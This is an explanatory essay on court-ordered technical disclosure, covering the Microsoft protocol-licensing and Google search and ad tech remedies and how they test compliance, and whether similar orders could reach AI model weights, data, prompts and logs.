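# Court-ordered technical disclosure: what past technology cases show, and whether it could work for AI models

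## Disclosure orders and the parts of an AI model

In court-ordered technical disclosure, a court makes a technology company reveal how its product works or license that knowledge to others. The best-known examples come from antitrust law, which forbids a company to win or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Microsoft had to license the rules that Windows PCs use to exchange messages with servers. A US judge found in 2024 that Google had unlawfully kept its monopoly in internet search, and Google must share some of the data behind its search engine. These orders are among the nearest precedents for one that would cover the internals of an AI model, meaning the numbers, data, code and records that produce its behaviour, though neither order covers such internals.

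In law, a remedy is something a court orders to repair or prevent a wrong. A *disclosure remedy* is an order that makes a company reveal or license technical information, either after a finding of wrongdoing or as part of a settlement.

### Four purposes of forced disclosure

Most antitrust disclosure aims to help rivals compete. Page and Childers (2007), who followed the Microsoft licences through their first years, explain in *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy* that the short-term goal was to let outside developers write programs for non-Microsoft servers that worked with Windows PCs just as programs for Microsoft's own servers did. In the Google search case, the US District Court for the District of Columbia explained in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) of 2 September that making Google share data about its index of web pages and about users' behaviour takes from Google the fruits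 of its unlawful acts and promotes competition. Rivals build products on what they receive, so the material must be accurate and must be updated as the defendant changes its own product.

A litigant may instead want the same technology to prove a case. Suppose a patent owner suspects that a competitor's program copies an invention. The screen shows what the program does but not how it does it, so the owner's expert needs to read the code. The expert may need only a few files, and only until the case ends. Nobody has to license anything or supply updates.

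Disclosure can also let an overseer verify that a company obeys an order. The Microsoft and Google judgments each set up a technical committee, a panel of outside experts who check compliance at the defendant's expense. The panel may have to inspect the product itself, because the company's description of it could be wrong. Customers can sometimes do part of the checking. Google must publish material changes to its advertising auctions, partly because the court wanted to stop it from raising prices by adjusting the auctions in secret.

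Finally, disclosure can keep a product usable if its maker fails. A hospital that runs its wards on one supplier's software would be in trouble if the supplier went bankrupt and nobody else could repair the program. Such customers often insist on source code escrow, in which the supplier deposits its code with a neutral third party, who releases it only if stated events occur, such as bankruptcy. Escrow is usually set up by contract, but a court could also order a deposit.

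A drafter who confuses these purposes will order the wrong disclosure. A rival server company may need only a good written description of how Windows communicates with a server. That description would be nearly useless to the hospital, which needs the code, the tools that turn the code into a running program, and someone who understands both.

### Remedy and discovery

Discovery is the exchange of evidence before trial. Under the US federal rules, each side can demand documents, data and code that bear on the claims in the case, without first proving anything. If the material is secret, the judge can issue a protective order, which typically lets only lawyers and approved experts see it and forbids them to use it outside the lawsuit. An expert who learned a competitor's protocol this way could testify about it but could not use it to build a compatible product.

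A disclosure remedy comes at the end of a case, and its recipients are allowed to use what they learn, though the permission can be narrow. The Microsoft judgments, as quoted by Page and Childers, gave licensees the protocols "for the sole purpose of" interoperating with Windows.

Discovery is also limited to what someone has kept, which matters for any technology that produces records as it runs. The US Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) accuses Google of systematically destroying internal employee communications for several years after Google received a litigation hold, the instruction to preserve evidence for a lawsuit. As a remedy, a court can order a company to create and keep records from then on.

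Some disclosure remedies follow a contested hearing, and others take the form of a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce as its own order. Microsoft's case produced both. The federal government and nine states settled. The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2002) records that the parties consented and that no party made any admission on fact or law, although an appeals court had upheld much of the case against Microsoft 17 months earlier. Other states refused to settle and asked the judge for much more, but she gave them essentially the same terms.

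### What a company can disclose: the example of a print job

Printing a document from an office computer to a printer attached to a server involves most of the things that courts have made software companies disclose.

To print, the word processor calls functions that Windows already has, so it does not need to contain all the instructions itself. An *application programming interface* (API) is the set of calls through which one program uses another's functions. To show how this saves work, Page and Childers give the example of the window that appears when a user opens a file. A programmer could write the code to draw it bit by bit, or could call one Windows function that does the whole job. Windows offers thousands of such functions.

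Next the file has to reach the server. The PC sends a request to start a print job, the server accepts, the PC sends the pages, and the server confirms that they have arrived or reports an error. A *communications protocol* is the set of rules for such an exchange. The Microsoft consent decree defined it as rules for the "format, semantics, timing, sequencing, and error control" of messages. These rules set how messages are laid out, what they mean, when and in what order the computers send them, and what happens if something goes wrong.

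The programs on both the PC and the server are built from *source code*, the text that programmers write. *Documentation* is a written description of an API or a protocol. If it is good enough, an outside programmer can use it to write a compatible program without seeing the source code.

A company that wants to sell a rival print server can make it work with Windows in two ways. It can make the server follow the protocol that Windows uses, so that an unmodified PC can print through it. Engineers call this native interoperation, and it requires knowledge of the protocol. Or the company can install its own software on every PC and have that software call the Windows API, which Microsoft publishes. Page and Childers report that Novell, a competitor in server software, did this and offered users more features than Microsoft's comparable tools did. Some protocols are public standards, which a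 rival could follow without permission. But Microsoft had added private extensions to some of them that let a Windows PC deal differently with a Microsoft server than with anyone else's, and these extensions were among the details outsiders could not look up.

The seemingly clear line between documentation and source code caused trouble in practice. During failed settlement talks in 2000, one draft would have required Microsoft to disclose "technical information" that let Windows PCs and servers work together. Page and Childers recount that the phrase could have been read to include Microsoft's source code. A later draft spelled out the phrase at length, including file formats, error codes and encryption algorithms.

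### The parts of a large language model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, works by predicting text. Software first cuts the user's text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model combines these numbers with its weights, layer after layer, and the last layer yields a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. In symbols:

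p(next token | text so far) = f(text so far; W)

Here f is the architecture, the fixed plan of the calculation, and W is the weights. The weights are the same for every user, but the activations, the intermediate results inside f, differ for every text.

Developers find W by training. They start with random weights, run the model on a stretch of existing text, compare its prediction with the token that came next, and adjust all the weights slightly to make that token more probable. They repeat this over an enormous quantity of text. In post-training, they adjust the weights further using examples of good answers, people's ratings, and tasks that a program can grade. This turns the text predictor into an assistant that answers questions.

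Who sees each part of a model depends mainly on whether the model is closed or open-weight. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and let customers use the model over the internet, while developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download.

| Part | What it is | Who normally sees it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Architecture | The plan of the calculation: how many layers, how large, how connected | The developer's engineers; everyone, if the model is open-weight |
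| Weights | Billions of numbers, set in training, that determine how input becomes output | A restricted group of the developer's staff; everyone, if the model is open-weight |
| Activations | The intermediate numbers that the model computes for one particular input | Usually nobody, unless a researcher with access to the weights records them |
| Training data | The text and other material for the first, largest stage of training | The developer's data staff; suppliers know their own share |
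| Post-training data | Example answers, ratings and graded tasks for the later stage | The developer's staff and the contractors who write and rate answers |
| Training and serving code | The programs that set the weights, and the programs that run the finished model for users | The developer's engineers, and any outside company that runs the model |
| System prompt | Instructions placed ahead of the user's text, often hidden from the user | Whoever wrote it, and the company that runs the model; some developers publish theirs |
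| Written reasoning | Text that the model produces on the way to its answer | The developer; users of closed models often get only a summary |
| Logs | Stored records of requests, answers, actions and errors | The company that runs the service; users can usually see their own conversations |

The dispute over Microsoft's protocols, illustrated by the print job, concerned an interface, the place where one company's product connects to another's. The developer of a closed AI model usually has little to hide at its interface, because it publishes the API and documentation that customers need to use the service. Customers send text and get text back, but they see almost none of the parts listed in the table.

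The terms used in older disclosure orders also don't fit AI models neatly. An order for a chatbot's "source code" would cover the training and serving code but might well miss the weights, which the serving code needs to produce any answer. Weights are numbers, not text that a programmer can read. A model with 70 billion of them, at two bytes each, fills a 140-gigabyte file, and how much an expert could learn from that file is a separate and harder question.

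The parts also differ in how long they last. Weights and code remain in storage. Activations vanish almost at once, but anyone with the weights, the code and the exact input can recompute them exactly or almost exactly. If the company has deleted logs or written reasoning, however, a second run may produce different text, because the software normally picks each token partly at random.

### The Microsoft and Google search cases

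The United States and a group of states sued Microsoft on 18 May 1998. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had unlawfully protected its monopoly in PC operating systems. Microsoft had targeted Netscape's web browser and Sun's Java, which might have allowed developers to write programs for any operating system. The appeals court also threw out an order to split Microsoft in two and sent the question of remedy to a new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who entered the judgments in November 2002. The appeals court affirmed them in June 2004. Some provisions lapsed in November 2007, but Microsoft twice agreed to extend those on technical information, and the decree ended on 12 May 2011, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *The Microsoft Consent Decree Expires*. Meanwhile, the European Commission, which enforces competition law for the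 European Union, pursued its own case over Windows servers.

The Google search case began on 20 October 2020, when the Justice Department and 11 states sued. Judge Amit Mehta found Google liable on 5 August 2024 (Badini, 2025, *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google*). By the remedy hearings, AI chatbots had become a possible threat to search engines, and Mehta extended parts of the remedy to cover them. His opinion of 2 September 2025 settled the outline, but the two sides disagreed about what it meant and submitted competing texts. He entered the final judgment, which has a six-year term, on 5 December 2025. In a second *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of Columbia, issued the same day, he reminded the parties that only the judgment is binding and that the opinions explain it. He also named OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo among the companies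 that should have no trouble renewing their status as qualified competitors, the firms certified to receive Google's data and search results.

Google filed its notice of appeal on 16 January 2026, as Bloomberg Law's *Google to Appeal US Court Ruling of Illegal Monopoly in Search* (2026) reported. The remedies took effect on 3 February. By late May Google had not had to hand over any data, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026), because the licence terms, privacy safeguards and criteria for recipients did not yet exist.

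Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs appealed on the day the remedies took effect. They object only to Mehta's refusal to ban Google's payments to the companies that distribute its search engine. Google is challenging both the finding of liability and the data-sharing order, so a complete victory would end the disclosure before its fourth anniversary, and perhaps before any rival had built much on it. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The US Department of Justice brief of 21 October 2026 still listed the argument as unscheduled.

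## Deciding whether disclosure fits the wrong

The data-sharing order that Google is appealing was one of several possible remedies. A judge who finds that a company broke the law can make it pay damages, ban the unlawful conduct, order it to disclose or license technology, or break it up. The judge can also do less and leave the industry to a regulator, if one exists.

Page and Childers prefer remedies that leave the judge the least to supervise. Their first choice is to make the company pay, because a company that expects to pay more than it gained has no reason to repeat the offence, and nobody has to watch it. Where nobody can measure the harm, they would accept a narrow ban on a practice that the trial showed to be harmful. They think court-ordered breakups have usually not been worthwhile, with the AT&T telephone breakup as the main exception. They also distrust orders that require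 a company to help its rivals, because judges are generalists with many other cases, and software changes faster than litigation moves. Judge Kollar-Kotelly compared designing the Microsoft remedy to "trying to shoe a galloping horse."

Money does not fix every harm, though. Microsoft paid billions of dollars to settle the private lawsuits that followed the government's case, but a payment does not give a server company the details of how Windows exchanges messages. Disclosure makes most sense when unlawful conduct has left rivals without something that only the defendant can supply.

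### The tailoring rule

In 2001, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, threw out the order to split Microsoft and told the trial court to devise a remedy "tailored to fit the wrong creating the occasion" for it. This is the leading US statement on choosing an antitrust remedy. The D.C. Circuit recounted its reasons in *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004). The first trial judge had held no hearing on disputed facts about the remedy and had given inadequate reasons for it, and the appeal had sharply reduced the violations on which he relied.

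A tailored remedy can still go beyond banning what the company did. Mehta (2025), in *United States v. Google LLC*, took his aims from the same 2001 ruling: free the market from the unlawful conduct, take away what the company gained by it, and leave no practices in place that are likely to produce a new monopoly. The Supreme Court had held in 1947 that a judge may also ban other ways of reaching the same end, even if the defendant has not yet used them. The D.C. Circuit accepted this in 2004 but added that a judge has less freedom to impose such bans because, without a finding of liability as a guide, they might block conduct that would have served consumers. For a breakup, the court requires a clearer showing that the illegal conduct caused the company's dominance. In practice, more drastic orders need stronger proof.

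Once the government has proved a violation, it gets the benefit of the doubt about the remedy. Mehta applied that principle in his December 2025 opinion for the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (2025), but he still wanted evidence that each term would work. He had refused to make Google share its advertising data because the plaintiffs had not shown how this would increase competition in search advertising.

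### Trinko and the "central planners"

In the United States, even a monopolist may normally choose whom to deal with, so a company that keeps an interface secret usually breaks no law. The Supreme Court gave its best-known defence of this position in *Verizon v. Trinko* in 2004. Congress had required local telephone companies to share their networks with new rivals. A law firm that was a customer of one rival alleged that Verizon handled rivals' orders badly to keep its own customers. The Court held that this would not violate antitrust law even if true.

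The justices worried that forced sharing would weaken the owner's incentive to build something valuable, and also that of rivals, who could borrow it instead. They also feared that making competitors negotiate would help them collude. And they warned that forced sharing makes courts act as "central planners" who must identify the right price, quantity and other terms. For a software interface, those terms would include the licence fee, how detailed the documentation must be, and how soon updates must follow a product change.

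The Court left a narrow exception. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the owner of three ski mountains stopped selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth, and refused to sell lift tickets to that rival even at the retail price. The justices saw this as giving up profitable sales to hurt a competitor. The exception did not cover Verizon, because it had never shared its network voluntarily.

The usual reply is that *Trinko* concerned liability, or whether a refusal to share is itself unlawful, while a judge who orders disclosure as a remedy has already found some other violation. Mehta cited the *Trinko* warning against duties that a court cannot explain or supervise, but he took it to mean that he had to explain his terms in detail. Courts can also avoid some of the planning. Mehta let Google supply search results to rivals largely on its ordinary commercial terms, so he did not have to set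 a price. Federal judges in New York have had the power to set fees for the music-licensing body ASCAP since 1950, under an antitrust decree. *Trinko* also relied partly on telephone regulators already policing Verizon, whereas search engines had no comparable regulator.

The worry about incentives also applies to the rivals, since Mehta found that Google's contracts had discouraged other companies from investing in search. But the practical part of the warning still holds despite all these replies, because even a judge with every right to order disclosure must find out whether the company has disclosed enough.

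### The Microsoft protocol clause

The clause that made Microsoft license the protocols that PCs and servers use to communicate is a hard test of the tailoring rule, because no court had found that Microsoft withheld them unlawfully. The proven violations concerned Netscape's browser and Sun's Java, which are both middleware, meaning software that runs on an operating system and offers its own APIs. Page and Childers object that the protocols had "almost nothing to do with" the government's case. They argue that an order against conduct no court has condemned is less likely to remove a real obstacle to competition and more likely to do unintended harm.

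Kollar-Kotelly reasoned that an order covering only software on the PC could become obsolete before it expired. Developers had begun to write programs that called on APIs in server operating systems, so servers might offer the alternative to Windows that Netscape and Java had once promised.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the clause, partly because it was narrow. Kollar-Kotelly had limited it to native interoperation, leaving out connections that need extra software on the PC because they were further from the market that Microsoft had monopolised. Massachusetts, the only state to appeal, wanted much broader disclosure, including the protocols between Microsoft's email server and its email program. The appeals court said that a basic link was enough, and that going further without a finding of liability would have been risky.

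Both courts refused to give rivals the product itself. The states had asked for APIs, but they defined "interoperate" so broadly that it covered essentially any two pieces of Microsoft software on a PC. Kollar-Kotelly found that competitors could have used the disclosures to clone Windows for far less than Microsoft had spent developing it. Outside programs might also have relied on unstable internal interfaces, and then failed or crashed Windows.

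The states also wanted Microsoft to license the source code of its browser, Internet Explorer, to anyone, royalty-free. Kollar-Kotelly refused because this would have directly helped makers of rival operating systems, whom Microsoft had harmed only indirectly if at all. She also considered it a "de facto divestiture," which required the same stronger proof of causation as a breakup. By that reasoning, an order to publish the weights of a leading AI model would probably count as a partial breakup too, since anyone with the weights and suitable hardware could offer much the same product.

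Page and Childers conclude that the protocol clause did not open the PC market to greater competition. The clause's loose connection to the U.S. case can't fully explain this, because the European Commission also struggled to get usable documentation from Microsoft, even though the violation proven in Europe was withholding that information.

### Europe: refusal as the violation

In 1998, Sun asked Microsoft for the information its servers needed to work with Windows PCs as well as Microsoft's own servers did. The European Commission decided in 2004 that Microsoft had abused its dominant position by refusing. The Court of First Instance, then the European Union's second-highest court, upheld that finding in September 2007.

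European law also lets companies choose their customers in ordinary cases. But a dominant company can break the law by refusing a licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The information is indispensable for competing in a neighbouring market.
- The refusal is likely to eliminate effective competition there.
- The refusal keeps a new product from consumers who would want it.
- The company has no objective justification.

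The court did not read these conditions strictly. The Commission did not have to wait until the last rival had left the market, and it could meet the new-product condition by showing that the refusal held back technical development. Microsoft argued that sharing would destroy its incentive to innovate, but the court found that it had not proved this. The order covered interface specifications but not source code, so rivals still had to write their own server software.

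Microsoft had unlawfully withheld information, so the Commission ordered the company to supply it. US plaintiffs usually have to prove some other kind of violation and then show how disclosure would help to remedy it.

### Google search: data but no breakup

In the search case, the connection was data. Google had paid phone makers, browser developers and wireless carriers to make its search engine the default, under exclusive contracts that covered about half of all US queries. Each query also gives a search engine data about what users want. Mehta cited an analysis of 3.7 million distinct phrases searched for in one week on Google, Microsoft's Bing or both. Of these, 93% were searched for only on Google and 4.8% only on Bing. He concluded that the contracts had contributed directly to this gap, which made the data one of the fruits of the violation. Google objected that he should first calculate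 how much of its advantage came from the unlawful contracts, but he found no legal authority that required such precision.

Google proposed only a ban on the exclusive terms. Mehta accepted the ban but thought it would change little by itself. Phone makers and browser developers would be free to choose another search engine, but an Apple executive testified that Google was still the best choice for Apple's customers. Rivals had too little data to improve quickly. So Mehta ordered Google to share part of its data, and narrowed the datasets to fit the violation.

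The plaintiffs also wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, whose default setting accounts for a fifth of US searches. Mehta refused because Google had not used Chrome to impose the unlawful contracts, and because its dominance also had lawful causes, such as better search quality and years of investment. Under the sliding scale, a breakup requires a stronger causal link than data sharing does, and the evidence was strong enough only for data sharing. He also expected a sale to be "incredibly messy and highly risky," since Chrome depends on Google's servers, engineers and private APIs.

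Generative AI was outside the two markets that Google had monopolised, general search and the text advertisements shown alongside it. At the trial on liability, no witness had described chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. Mehta included chatbots in the remedy, reasoning that they answer many of the same questions as search engines and that Google must not carry its dominance from search into chatbots. In support, he cited Kollar-Kotelly's 2002 opinion, including a page where she compared server software to the middleware in her case.

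He then narrowed the plaintiffs' definition, which covered any product that uses generative AI and would have included features of Gmail and Google Photos. Under the final judgment of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, a product counts only if one of its principal functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics from publicly available information. AI companies can therefore qualify for Google's search data, and the contract rules cover Google's Gemini app.

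### Google's advertising technology

A second Google case, before Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia, concerned the software that sells advertising space on websites. When a page loads, the publisher's ad server decides which advertisement to show, and an ad exchange runs an auction among advertisers for the space. Google owns both a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX. Brinkema ruled in April 2025 that Google had unlawfully tied the two together.

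On 2 September 2026 she rejected the plaintiffs' structural proposals. *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange* (Rijo, 2026) lists these as the sale of AdX, the publication of DFP's final auction logic as open-source code, and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law* quotes her as calling a breakup "neither realistic nor needed." In both the Microsoft and advertising cases, the plaintiffs asked for source code to be opened to everyone, and the judge ordered connections instead.

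According to Montoya (2026), in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech*, Brinkema thought a breakup was too complex and that data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result. She faulted the plaintiffs for having no buyer ready, and thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Montoya disagrees, arguing that she gave too little weight to evidence that Google had repeatedly replaced one unfair policy with another.

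Google must instead connect AdX and DFP to Prebid, open-source software that lets publishers collect bids from several sources, according to the Department of Justice (2026). AdX must also send real-time bids to competing ad servers. Google had agreed during the remedies phase to disclose how its auctions work. Brinkema set a six-year term and ordered the parties to start appointing a monitor and a technical committee immediately.

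The objection to such terms is that somebody has to notice when Google breaks them. ABC News' *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business* (2026) reports that government lawyers warned Google could still manipulate its algorithms "in ways too difficult to detect." Google estimates that the exchange technology handles 55 million requests a second. A sale of AdX would have needed less monitoring, because a new owner would have had little reason to favour DFP. Because Google keeps both, the remedy depends on how much the monitor can inspect. Rijo reports that the two sides were still disputing the monitor's powers when they filed a joint draft judgment on 2 October. The government also wanted Google to open its exchange within six months, while Google wanted twelve.

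### Which claims could reach the inside of an AI model

If an AI developer gained a monopoly in chatbots through exclusive contracts with phone makers, the likely remedy, based on the search case, would be a ban on the contracts and perhaps some sharing of data from users' conversations. Rivals would have trouble getting the weights, because of the objection to cloning on which the states lost in Microsoft. The monopoly could also be difficult to prove. Mehta found the generative AI business highly competitive in 2025, with many new entrants, even though OpenAI calculated its own US share at about 85% in December 2024.

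A copyright owner whose books were used in the training data wants payment or an end to the copying. US courts can award damages, forbid further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. To check that a developer has removed a book, an expert might need to inspect the training data. A court could more easily extend an order to the weights if they count as a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court held that a model contained reproductions of song lyrics it had memorised, while the English High Court held that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy.

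In a product liability case, the plaintiff claims that a defective product caused an injury. Internal records may be vital evidence, but the plaintiff can get them through discovery, and the normal remedy is damages. In 2025, however, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI and asked for regular audits by an independent monitor as well as damages. To justify an audit of the model itself, a plaintiff would have to show that the defect was likely to continue and that outside tests could not find it.

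Disclosure fits deception best. If a developer lied about how its model works or what it does with users' data, the obvious remedy is to make it tell the truth and let someone check. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, already has a precedent for this. In 2011 it accused Google of deceptive privacy practices, and Google agreed to independent privacy assessments for 20 years. A similar order against an AI developer could give an assessor access to whatever bears on the false statement. For a lie about hidden instructions, that would be the system prompts and the logs. The assessor would need the model's weights only if there were no other way to test the statement.

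### Secrecy, property and speech

Developers would also object that disclosure destroys trade secrets, whose value depends on secrecy. US courts can order disclosure of trade secrets, but they limit who may see them and for what purpose. The European court in the Microsoft case assumed that the protocols deserved the same protection as patents or copyrighted works, and still upheld the duty to license them. But these precedents mostly concern interfaces or confidential inspection, so they give much less support to an order that hands a rival the whole product.

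The property objection has a stronger basis in US constitutional law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it reveals data it had promised to keep confidential. One answer is to let the company charge for what it must share. In 1945, the Court refused to approve royalty-free patent licences as an antitrust remedy, but two years later it approved licences at reasonable royalties. Microsoft could also charge for its protocols. An inspection by an overseer takes less from the company, because the company keeps the secret and its commercial value.

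Finally, a developer might argue that the order compels it to speak. US courts have treated computer code as speech, although they let the government regulate what code does. Weights are a harder case, since no person wrote them. The strength of the objection also depends on what the order requires. In 2016 Apple argued that the government could not make it write new software to unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, partly because this would be compelled speech. Investigators got into the phone another way, and no appeals court decided the point. An order to give existing files to an expert in confidence is easier to defend, because courts demand documents in almost every lawsuit. An order to publish an explanation of a model's behaviour would be more vulnerable, especially if the developer had to state opinions it does not hold.

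## Specifying and testing a disclosure: the Microsoft protocol orders

A court that orders a company to disclose technical information needs a way to tell whether the company has complied. The Microsoft judgments of 2002 did not provide one for communications protocols, so Microsoft, the government's lawyers and the technical committee had to work one out afterwards, and they were still arguing about it six years later.

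### APIs and protocols

The judgments had separate clauses for APIs and protocols. Section III.D made Microsoft disclose the APIs through which its own middleware, such as its web browser, used Windows, so that a rival browser could call the same functions. Section III.E made Microsoft license the protocols that came with Windows and that PCs used, without added software, to communicate with Microsoft servers.

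Microsoft carried out III.D without much trouble. *Microsoft Touts Antitrust Compliance* (Carlson, 2002) reported that Microsoft would publish, for free from 28 August 2002, 272 internal APIs used by five programs: Internet Explorer, Windows Media Player, Windows Messenger, Outlook Express and Microsoft's version of Java. By July 2003 Microsoft put the number at about 290, according to Page and Childers. The company already published Windows APIs on a website for outside developers, so it only had to add to its existing documentation. The task also had fairly clear limits, because an investigator could check which Windows functions each of the five programs called.

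Section III.E offered no such starting point. Page and Childers (2009), in *Measuring Compliance with Compulsory Licensing Remedies in the American Microsoft Case*, point out that Microsoft had never formally documented these protocols, even for its own staff. The main record of how they worked was the Windows source code. Government lawyers had underestimated the work involved when they asked for a similar disclosure in 2000. They told the court that it would not be a significant burden because Microsoft routinely documented technical information. That was true of its APIs, but Microsoft had disclosed relatively few of its protocols.

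Section III.E required Microsoft to make the protocols available for others to use, but set no standard for the documentation. The Justice Department explained in 2001 that licensees must receive enough information to use every function of each protocol. That explanation was not part of the judgment, and Page and Childers note that Microsoft never explicitly endorsed this reading.

Before the judge approved the decree, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that opposed the settlement, warned that no objective observer could know precisely which APIs or protocols Microsoft had to disclose. It predicted that either everyone would ignore the decree or the court would have to define the terms during enforcement. The prediction was too pessimistic about the APIs but close to what happened with the protocols, except that the parties and the technical committee did most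 of the defining, under pressure from the judge.

### The security exceptions

Section III.J let Microsoft withhold some material. As the US District Court for the District of Columbia summarised it in January 2008, Microsoft did not have to disclose anything that would compromise the security of "a particular installation" of encryption, authentication, anti-virus, anti-piracy or similar software. It could also withhold material if a government agency lawfully told it to, and it could require licensees to have a valid business purpose.

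An exception for authentication could have exempted much of what III.E required Microsoft to disclose, because a server normally has to check who a user is before it opens a file or prints a page. The Computer & Communications Industry Association argued that the exceptions would let Microsoft avoid its disclosure obligations. But the words "a particular installation" allow a narrower reading. On that reading, Microsoft could withhold one customer's secrets, such as the keys that encrypt its messages, which a rival has no use for. It would still have to disclose the general method PCs and servers use to exchange encrypted messages, which a rival needs.

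Microsoft seems to have read the exceptions narrowly, at least at first. Carlson reports that it withheld two items: an API connected with Windows File Protection (which stops other programs from overwriting system files) and a protocol for a particular way of signing data sent over a network. The technical committee was building a test program for the authentication task in 2004, so Microsoft had evidently not used the exception to remove authentication from the programme.

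### The first 5,000 pages

Microsoft launched its licensing programme on 6 August 2002, with 113 protocols in 12 groups, each for a task such as file sharing or media streaming. About ten technical writers had worked full-time for nine months and produced more than 5,000 pages of documentation, or roughly 45 pages per protocol.

For the first year and a half, the plaintiffs concentrated on the licence terms. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, they first reported a complaint about the documentation itself in January 2004, and a second in April. The committee investigated, and the plaintiffs concluded that the documents needed substantial revision before licensees could use them for a broad range of products. This became clear only after some licensees had tried to work with the documents, and could not have been learned from the page count.

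Microsoft and the committee then wrote a 40-page standard for the documentation, and Microsoft released a new version of the documents in December 2004. Many of the early changes made the documents easier to search and navigate. However, Microsoft distributed them in a copy-protected format that did not support bookmarks or notes, and licensees had to read them in Internet Explorer. At the plaintiffs' request, Microsoft agreed to supply them as PDFs.

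The plaintiffs thought the new version was much better but were not confident that a licensee could build working software from it. Microsoft was already sure it had met its obligations. The 40-page standard could not settle this, because both sides could read the same chapter and disagree about whether it was complete.

### Building software from the documents

The parties agreed to find out by experiment. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* of January 2005 set out a one-year plan in which the committee's engineers would try to write software from the documentation. If the documents were good enough, the engineers should succeed. Page and Childers describe the procedure, which went roughly as follows:

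1. An engineer takes the documentation for one task, such as printing, and writes a small program that performs it. The parties called this program a prototype implementation.
2. The engineer runs the prototype and compares what happens on the network with what the documentation describes.
3. If the documentation is wrong, unclear or incomplete, the engineer reports a technical documentation issue (TDI), and the committee sends it to Microsoft.
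4. Microsoft has 7, 17 or 32 days to resolve the issue, depending on its importance.
5. Microsoft corrects the documentation, and the engineer continues with the corrected version.

Suppose the documents list the error message a server sends when its print queue is full, but omit how long the PC then waits before trying again. A Microsoft engineer could look this up in the source code, but an outsider would have to guess, and a server built on the wrong guess might lose print jobs. The omission would count as a TDI even though Windows worked perfectly, because a TDI records a fault in the documents, not the protocol.

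The committee planned to develop each prototype only as far as it needed to judge the matching part of the documentation, and did not plan to give any of them to licensees. This kept the work manageable, but the committee still needed up to twenty more engineers. Building prototypes exposes problems that someone reading the documentation would probably miss, such as two protocols that work separately but fail when a program uses them in the wrong order.

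The court could also track Microsoft's progress by counting TDIs. By February 2006 the committee had filed more than 1,000, and Microsoft had resolved only about 300. According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia, the plaintiffs had already complained in January that Microsoft was well behind its deadlines.

These totals are good evidence that Microsoft was not keeping up, but a poor measure of how bad the documents were. Page and Childers explain that a TDI could be a spelling mistake, a technical error, or information that an engineer could not find. Microsoft's replies suggest that it blamed some TDIs on the engineers' lack of skill. The total also depends on how thoroughly people search, so a committee that doubles its staff will find more faults in the same documents.

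### Parsers and the Troika project

A prototype can work even if the documents misdescribe a detail it never uses. The 2005 plan therefore included a second test, which Microsoft would run itself, to check the message layout piece by piece.

Computers exchange messages as long strings of numbers. A *parser* is a program that divides such a string into its parts and labels them. Page and Childers compare a message to a tax return with all the figures filled in but no printed form, which nobody could read. The parser is like a transparent copy of the form laid on top, so that each figure falls into a labelled box. Each protocol arranges its messages differently, so each needs its own parser.

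Microsoft already had a free tool, Network Monitor (NetMON), that captured network traffic and could parse some protocols. It agreed to write parsers for nearly all the rest. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Microsoft would build each parser from the documentation and run it on real messages captured in a test network. If the parser's labels did not match the captured data, Microsoft would correct both the parser and the documentation and try again. Because each parser was built from the documentation, errors in the documentation would show up in the parser. Licensees would also receive the parsers, which are useful for finding faults in network software.

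During the first half of 2005 the parties made this plan much more ambitious and gave it the code name Troika. The new tool was to parse live traffic between PCs and servers and automatically check every message against the documentation. This would have come close to automating the certification of compliance.

Microsoft could not build it in time. In October 2005 the company moved the best-case completion date to October 2006. The US District Court for the District of Columbia recounts that Microsoft admitted it had misjudged the size and difficulty of the job and had expected too much of existing technology. The tests involved tens of terabytes of data. The committee took over part of the work, and Microsoft finished a new version of NetMON in August 2006, apparently without the Troika features.

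The project was also limited by its test data. The committee analysed traffic that Microsoft had captured in its test laboratories in India and Redmond. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), filed in May, explains that this traffic covered few of the protocols. More programmers would not have solved this problem, because a parser can check only the messages in the traffic it is given. If a server sends a certain error message only when its disk is about to fail, weeks of normal traffic may not include that message, and someone has to trigger it deliberately to test its documentation.

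### What Europe ordered

By this time Microsoft was preparing a second set of documents for the European Commission. The Commission's 2004 order covered work group servers, which store files, run printers and manage user accounts for an office. The order, as Page and Childers quote it, required Microsoft to give rivals "complete and accurate specifications for the protocols" that its servers used for those services.

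Microsoft argued that the US programme already gave rivals what they needed. The Commission disagreed, partly because section III.E covered only traffic between a PC and a server. The European order also covered traffic between servers. In an office with several servers, a password that an employee changes on one must be updated on the others, or the employee will be locked out of files stored there. A rival server that worked with PCs but not with Microsoft servers would therefore be hard to sell to a business that already had some.

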